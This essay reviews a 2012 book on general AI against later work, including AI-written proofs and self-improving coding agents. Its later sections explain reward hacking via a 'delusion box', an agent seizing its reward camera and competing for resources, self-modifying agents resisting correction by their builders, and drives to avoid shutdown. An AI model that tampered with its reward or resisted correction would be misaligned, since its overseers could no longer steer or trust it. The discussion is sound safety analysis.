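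Tsvi Achler considered recognition the foundation of the other processes of intelligence. Most recognition programs in 2012 were "feedforward", meaning that information ran one way, from the image to the label. In Achler's mechanism, information also runs backwards, so the system's predictions affect how it interprets its input. People do something similar when they read a smudged letter correctly because only one letter would complete the word.

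Weeks after the book appeared, a feedforward network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet competition in labelling photographs. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the pictures, against 26.2% for the runner-up. This showed that recognition could improve greatly without feedback. But Achler was concerned with flexibility, which a fixed set of labels tests poorly.

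*Theory Blending as a Framework for Creativity in Systems for General Intelligence* (Martinez et al., 2012) bases creativity on mechanisms that people use, among them analogy, generalisation and the blending of concepts. In theory blending, a program finds the structure that two bodies of knowledge share and merges them into a third. The chapter uses the mathematics of a historical example, the complex plane, to show what such a program would have to do.

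One of the two theories is the algebra of complex numbers, which have the form *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1. It has a rule for multiplication:

$$(a+bi)(c+di) = (ac-bd) + (ad+bc)i$$

The other theory is the geometry of the plane. It has lengths, angles and points with coordinates (*a*, *b*), but no rule for multiplying two points. Both theories use pairs of ordinary numbers and add each member of the pair separately, so matching *a* + *bi* with the point (*a*, *b*) preserves addition. The blend keeps multiplication from the algebra and lengths and angles from the geometry.

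The blend produces a new fact that can't be expressed in either theory alone, which is that when two numbers are multiplied, their lengths multiply and their angles add. The number 1 + *i* has length √2 and an angle of 45 degrees, so its square should have length 2 and an angle of 90 degrees. Algebra gives the same result, since (1 + *i*)² = 2*i*. Multiplying by *i* is a quarter-turn, and two quarter-turns take 1 to −1. This gives a geometric meaning to the square root of −1, which had seemed impossible.

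The program also has to choose what to leave out. On the ordinary number line, every number is either larger or smaller than any other, and the square of any number except zero is positive. Carrying that ordering into the blend produces a contradiction, because the square of *i* is −1. Most possible blends of two theories are inconsistent or dull, and finding a good one is much of the creative work. *Theory blending* (Martinez, Abdel-Fattah and colleagues, 2017), published five years after the chapter, still described an algorithm in which a person takes part.

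Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2012 that computers were still far behind human intelligence in creativity. In mathematics this is no longer true. Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accepted in "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" (September 2026) that AI can now solve major problems, though they called this only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs that month that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean. The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers by nearly identical formulas. The determinant is easy to compute, but the proofs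 establish that, over ordinary numbers, nobody can compute the permanent with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in his post "VP ≠ VNP" (November 2026). Both companies build on language models, which get whatever ability they have to combine ideas from training, not from a hand-written blending procedure.

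### Consciousness

In *AGI and Machine Consciousness*, Manzotti and Chella (2012) review the issues a designer of a conscious agent would face: the agent's sense of its body and of time, its interaction with its surroundings, free will, experience, and the connection between consciousness and creativity. They conclude that general intelligence requires consciousness.

Zarkadakis (2026), in *General Artificial Intelligence needs Consciousness*, also concludes that general intelligence requires consciousness, but he argues from creativity. He claims that a machine that is intelligent but not conscious cannot be genuinely creative, for example by making original scientific discoveries. The proofs of 2026 make this hard to maintain. He would have to say either that the systems that produced them are conscious or that settling a famous problem after more than four decades is not an original discovery.

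In *Human and Machine Consciousness as a Boundary Effect in the Concept Analysis Mechanism* (2012), Loosemore argues that any sufficiently intelligent machine would be conscious. He addresses what the philosopher David Chalmers called the hard problem, which is why seeing red feels like something, over and above the brain's processing of colour. Loosemore notes that people cannot say what they want explained, only that every explanation leaves something out.

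Loosemore traces this to a mechanism for analysing concepts, which he thinks every general intelligence must have. When a person is asked what a chair is, the mechanism follows links from that concept to those that normally trigger it, such as legs, back and seat, and can then analyse each of these. But a signal from the eye triggers the concept of redness directly, so there are no simpler concepts beneath it. The mechanism still automatically returns an answer, a concept whose only content is itself. The person then reports that redness is certainly there and that nothing more can be said about it. Loosemore expects the same result for emotions and the sense of self.

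One objection is that this explains what people say about experience but not the experience itself. Loosemore replies that anyone who finds something missing has just applied the analysis mechanism to redness and got no result, as the theory predicts. But people would also find something missing if the theory really did leave something out, so their complaint is not evidence for the theory.

Loosemore holds that experience is real, not an illusion, but beyond scientific analysis. He thinks a machine with the same kind of analysis mechanism would have it too. People ordinarily call things more real the more immediate they are, he says, so it would be strange if the most immediate concepts of all were unreal. He argues that no theory of meaning can overrule this usage, because it would have to assume its own standards in order to justify them.

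He also makes predictions that could be tested once someone can rewire a brain or question an AGI. One is that if the sound of a cello triggered the concept that red light normally triggers, the subject would report a disembodied feeling of redness. A sceptic could accept every such report and still doubt that the subject felt anything. Reports from language models are even weaker evidence, because the models learned from human writing that redness is indescribable and can repeat this whether or not any analysis inside them has reached its limit. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel surveys the main theories and arguments in *AI and Consciousness* (2025) and thinks we will not know in time whether such machines are conscious.

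### The blueprints and the language models

Today's general systems grew out of language models, not out of any of the book's blueprints. Arel's is the closest, since developers now also combine deep learning with reinforcement learning, but a language model gets most of its knowledge from predicting text, before any reinforcement learning. LIDA's separate memories and Goertzel's many components have no clear counterpart inside the network, although developers do add some structure around it. A language model working as an agent repeatedly reads, chooses an action and looks at the result, often with a separate store of notes. This loop is a little like LIDA's cycle.

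In a *Nature* commentary, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argue that current systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards (reported by the philosophy site Daily Nous in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Researchers who still want a designed architecture can reply that GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory, which LIDA's designers had planned for from the beginning. That is a fair point about one component, but it does not show that the remaining components must also be designed in advance.

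Roitblat (2025) makes a broader case against generative models. He says they carry an "anthropogenic debt" because people supply the well-structured problems, the architecture and the training data, which leaves only simple computations for the machine. He adds that available methods cannot solve some kinds of problem, such as those that need a flash of insight. The VP ≠ VNP proofs are evidence against his claim that the machine's share is simple, but not against his point about autonomy, because people had formulated that problem decades earlier. If an architecture supplied by people counts as a debt, though, LIDA and Goertzel's diagram have a far larger one than a language model does, since their designers specified the parts of the mind one by one.

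## Goals, values and machines that change themselves

The book's only direct discussion of safety is "Social Questions", a section of about a page in Hutter's chapter. The chapters by Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, by Thórisson, and by Bach are less directly relevant because they cover where a machine's goals come from, or what happens to those goals when the machine learns or rewrites itself.

### Hutter's robot

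Hutter imagines a humanoid robot like Honda's ASIMO with AIXI for a brain. It observes through a camera and a microphone and acts through a loudspeaker and motors. Its reward combines its own "well-being", such as its battery level, with reward and punishment from human teachers. It starts with essentially no knowledge of the world, so without a teacher it would run out of battery. Hutter asks what would happen if someone released this robot into society, and he says researchers must rigorously investigate some of the questions before anyone risks it.

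He lists eleven topics, mostly with a single line on each. These are the ones that bear most on safety:

| Would the robot... | Hutter's answer |
|---|---|
| trust a teacher and learn from instruction? | Yes |
| hack its own reward, as if taking drugs? | Likely no, since it would die and lose long-term reward |
| copy itself? | Likely yes, if it believes copies are useful for its goals |
| kill itself? | Likely yes if its upbringing taught it to expect heaven, no if hell |
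| improve itself? | Likely yes, since this increases reward |
| manipulate or threaten its teacher? | Listed without a verdict |
| be friendly, selfish or murderous? | Open |

He also leaves open whether the robot needs an extra reward for curiosity, whether it can learn self-preservation, and how two AIXIs would treat each other. It is odd that he gives no verdict on manipulation, because his reason for expecting self-improvement applies there too, since threats increase reward if the teacher gives in to them.

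Hutter thought the answers would depend on the robot's upbringing. He also thought mathematicians could settle many of them, because AIXI has an exact definition. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which Hutter co-wrote, made some progress on suicide. It models death as the end of all further observations and shows that the agent behaves as if death had a reward of zero. If its rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent can therefore never gain by dying. Subtracting 1 from every reward means it can never lose by dying, although this doesn't change how it ranks the things it might do while alive. In this model, a robot that expected mostly punishment would prefer to stop existing, regardless of whether it believed in heaven.

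### Reward hacking

Tampering with one's own reward is called wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) traces the word to experiments in which rats with electrodes in their pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively instead of looking for food. Most reward hacking instead exploits a poorly chosen measure. For example, a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles may drive in circles. Its designers can fix that with a better measure of exploration, but this does not help if the robot can forge the reading.

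Beside his "likely no", Hutter referred readers to a paper that argues the opposite. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, give an agent modelled on AIXI a "delusion box", a device that can change its observations and rewards before they reach it. Suppose the agent thinks it has a working box with probability *p*, and expects an average reward of *r̄* (out of a maximum of 1) if it has a box and leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least *p*, because a working box can always deliver a reward of 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most *pr̄* + (1 − *p*), even if the agent would get the maximum reward whenever there is no box. So the agent uses the box at the latest when

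$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With an expected honest reward of 0.5, the agent has to be two-thirds sure of the box before it cheats. With 0.9, it has to be about 91% sure. A higher honest reward therefore delays the cheating, but prevents it only if that reward is already perfect.

Hutter answered "likely no" because he thought the drug would kill the robot. Ring and Orseau address this in the second half of their paper, where the environment can overwrite the agent's program. An agent that has fixed its reward at 1 can lose that reward only if something changes its program, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose sole task is to survive. Unlike a human addict, it can still reason and receive information about the world. The danger of death therefore gives it a reason to take the drug safely rather than abstain. Ring and Orseau argue this for a simple case, in which the agent knows its environment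 fully and only one other program could replace its own, but the logic does not seem to depend on those details.

Hutter later came to share their view. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, which he wrote with Michael Cohen and Badri Vellambi in 2020, cites Ring and Orseau for AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking". *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives a more general argument. Cohen and Hutter explained it for lay readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation.

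In one example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well, that reward equals the number on the box and that reward equals the number the camera sees. A rational agent will test them if doing so takes little effort, for instance by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It receives a reward of 1, which refutes the first hypothesis. Nothing can refute the second, because every reward the agent gets arrives through the camera.

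From then on the agent tries to ensure the camera sees a 1 forever. It can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids or people, so Cohen and Hutter expect it to compete with humanity for all the energy on Earth, and to win if it is advanced enough. Their stated assumptions include that the agent has no strong built-in convictions about such details, plans far ahead, and can gain that much power. The last assumption is the most debatable, but the wireheading, which Hutter had thought unlikely in 2012, does not depend on it.

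*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) starts from the pessimistic answer, that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. The paper extends the mathematics to agents that maximise a utility function, a rule chosen by the designer that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Choosing the rule does not obviously stop an agent from using the delusion box, because the rule scores the history of what the agent did and observed, and an agent can forge observations as well as rewards. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, whose goal also depends on what it observes, uses the box too.

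Of their four types of agent, only the knowledge-seeking one avoids the box, because forged inputs teach it nothing about the world. Ring and Orseau suggest that it may suit AGI best, but it has no more concern for people than the others do. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that curiosity is itself a source of power-seeking, since an agent that wants to reduce its uncertainty prefers situations in which it has many options and much control. Their proof supports a weaker claim than the title makes. Their measure of empowerment has two terms, one for how closely the agent's behaviour matches the best possible behaviour and one for its actual control over the future. They show that learning improves the first, but this does not imply that it improves the second.

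### The Gödel machine

Hutter's "likely yes" on self-improvement is incomplete because his theory does not allow for changes to AIXI's own program. AIXI stands outside its world, like a person playing a video game, as Wyeth and Hutter explain in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Nothing that happens in that world can alter the agent. Some later versions put the agent inside its world, but the one Wyeth and Hutter praise most still has unlimited computing power, and they say it is unclear how that version would treat self-improvement.

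Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is a design for a program whose main task is to change itself. In their chapter, he and Steunebrink discuss how to build one. Steunebrink explained the design in a 2013 interview, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. Steunebrink was already working with MIRI on the implementation at the time.

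The machine has three parts. Solver does the useful work, such as one task after another in some environment. Searcher looks for beneficial changes to any of the software, itself included. Scheduler divides the running time between them, and Searcher can rewrite that as well. At the start, Searcher may make a change only if it has proved that

$$u(\text{make this change now}) > u(\text{keep searching})$$

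where *u* is the total utility the machine can expect from then on, by the utility function its builders supplied. The right-hand side includes any better change that the old Searcher might still find. If a change would raise the expected total from 100 to 110, but searching on has an expected total of 120, the machine has to wait.

A Gödel machine must be able to read its own state while it runs in order to prove anything about itself. Steunebrink built a programming system called Sleight for this. It splits all computation into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them, which gave about 50 million possible interruptions a second on an ordinary desktop of the time. A process can then read and change its own code, its variables and its record of unfinished tasks. Sleight normally freezes the process being inspected, but it can also let the process keep running. A process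 that inspects itself this way keeps changing the state it is reading. Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved in 2013, but the full Gödel machine was still unfinished.

He named Löb's theorem as one remaining hurdle. Write □*P* for "the system can prove *P*". The theorem concerns any consistent formal system strong enough to reason about its own proofs:

$$\text{if the system proves } (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then it proves } P$$

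The formula in brackets expresses the system's trust that if it can prove *P*, then *P* is true. The system can prove this formula only for statements that it can also prove. For example, a system that proved "if I can prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" would also prove 0 = 1, so a consistent system cannot prove this about itself.

This matters most when Searcher considers replacing itself. A faster sorting routine in Solver poses no special problem, because Searcher can examine it directly. But the value of a new Searcher depends on changes it will make later, based on proofs not yet found. One way to justify the replacement would be to prove that whatever the new Searcher proves will be true, but Löb's theorem rules this out if both use the same formal system. The old Searcher can prove this about a successor that uses a weaker system, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.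 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of MIRI described the problem in a 2013 paper that Steunebrink cites.

Even a machine that got around Löb's theorem would be only as good as its initial utility function. Ring and Orseau remark in a footnote that a Gödel machine would not avoid the delusion box. If the function counts reward received, then a rewrite that takes over the reward channel does increase utility, and Searcher can prove it. The values come from whoever writes the function before the machine starts. They are hard to correct afterwards because the machine evaluates a proposed correction with the old function, which will usually count it as a loss. Its builders would have to reward it from the start for accepting corrections, and the design does not specify how.

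### Testing instead of proof

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, gave up proof altogether because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system will help. Even an extra testing tool, for example, may only confuse a coding agent. Their machine makes the change and measures the result.

The machine starts with one coding agent, a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round the machine picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version then takes a coding test. If it still runs and can edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Two ancestors of the best agent scored worse than their parents, so the machine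 would have missed that agent if it had kept only improvements.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the success rate had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes instead, progress soon tapered off. This supports the claim, also made in Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, that agents that got better at coding also got better at improving themselves. But the machine improved only the code around its language model, which never changed.

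Successors have mostly refined the search. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent compare its failures on several tasks, or examine how an agent from another line handled a task it had failed. They raised the Polyglot score of a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3%, above GPT-5's score. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 96.9% with the same evolved code. Because the underlying models differ, the gap between 30.7% and 93.3% does not measure progress in self-improvement.

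In these machines, the benchmark serves as the utility function. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could make bad behaviour worse from one generation to the next. They found no harmful behaviour, and they ran the agents in isolation, with time limits and a record of every change. People could also correct the system more easily than they could a Gödel machine, because the agents could not change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Zhang and colleagues list making those rules modifiable as future work, which would remove part of that advantage.

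### Seeds and drives

Muehlhauser asked Steunebrink how an agent could keep the same goals while changing itself. Steunebrink answered that builders might need to raise such systems like children, testing them occasionally and correcting them if necessary. He also pointed to Thórisson's work, in which he took part.

Thórisson had spent nearly two decades on what he calls constructionist AI, in which people write each module by hand and then connect them. He concluded that no such method would lead to general intelligence, because a general system must handle tasks its designers never foresaw. In constructivist AI, the designers instead write a small "seed" from which the system grows its own knowledge and skills. According to Muehlhauser's interview *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI* (2014), the system must be able to inspect itself, manage its limited time and attention, and program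 itself. Its code consists of very small pieces with predictable running times, so that it can reason about how long its own operations take.

AERA, which Thórisson built with Eric Nivel and others, learned to conduct a spoken interview by watching people in a mock television interview. Its values come from its programmers, who write its top-level goals, or drives, into the seed. AERA then works out its own subgoals.

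Muehlhauser asked whether designers should build AGI for safety from the ground up. Thórisson replied that fears of superhuman AI, such as Stephen Hawking's, rest on the false premise that future systems will be as brittle and opaque as today's hand-written software. AERA uses explicit logic, so people can inspect how it works. It also models itself, which he thought would make it more predictable, much as people can predict that their grandmother will not rob a bank. He expected superhuman software to be more like an "autonomous hammer" than a madman.

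Muehlhauser objected that this was probably not what worried Hawking. He raised arguments from Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky that a capable system with almost any goal has reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, and asked whether Thórisson's points undercut those too. Thórisson replied, "Yes, absolutely," and the interview ended there.

Thórisson's arguments, at least as he stated them, don't show that AERA would be safe, because a predictable system with badly chosen drives will pursue them predictably. Readable logic is still an advantage over a neural network, because a programmer could notice a dangerous subgoal before the system acted on it. That only helps if someone is looking and the system lets them change it. Thórisson mentioned mechanisms that would make AERA preserve its environment instead of preserving itself above all else, but he didn't explain how they worked,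 and he stressed that the research was unfinished. People can predict a grandmother's behavior because they know her history and a great many other humans, but nobody has that kind of experience with a mind grown from a seed.

### Needs

Bach's chapter, "Modeling Motivation and the Emergence of Affect in a Cognitive Agent", goes further into what such drives might be. It builds on Dörner's Psi theory, which gives an agent a fixed set of needs. These include physical needs, such as energy and staying undamaged, a social need for acceptance by others, and cognitive needs for competence and for reducing uncertainty. When a need falls below its target level, the agent registers an urge, and whatever closes the gap produces a pleasure signal from which the agent learns. For example, a robot learns that being at the charging station relieves its need for energy, so the station becomes a goal without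 anyone programming the robot to look for it.

In Bach's model, emotions are not separate modules but arise from the state of the agent's needs and a few settings that affect all of its thinking, such as its arousal, the level of detail at which it perceives and plans, and how readily it switches goals. A sudden threat raises arousal and makes planning faster but cruder. Combined with the expectation of harm, these changes amount to something like fear.

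A need with a target is safer than AIXI's reward in one respect, because it can be satisfied. A full battery ends the urge to charge, whereas AIXI always seeks more reward. This protects only partly, since an agent that plans far enough ahead can always do more to make sure the battery stays full, which is the same problem as Cohen and Hutter's fortress.

The designer chooses the needs, and other people can influence what the agent learns to want by giving or withholding acceptance. Like the teachers of Hutter's robot, these people might be easier to manipulate than to please. The designer would still have to replace a badly chosen need, and Bach's list includes no need that would lead the agent to allow this.
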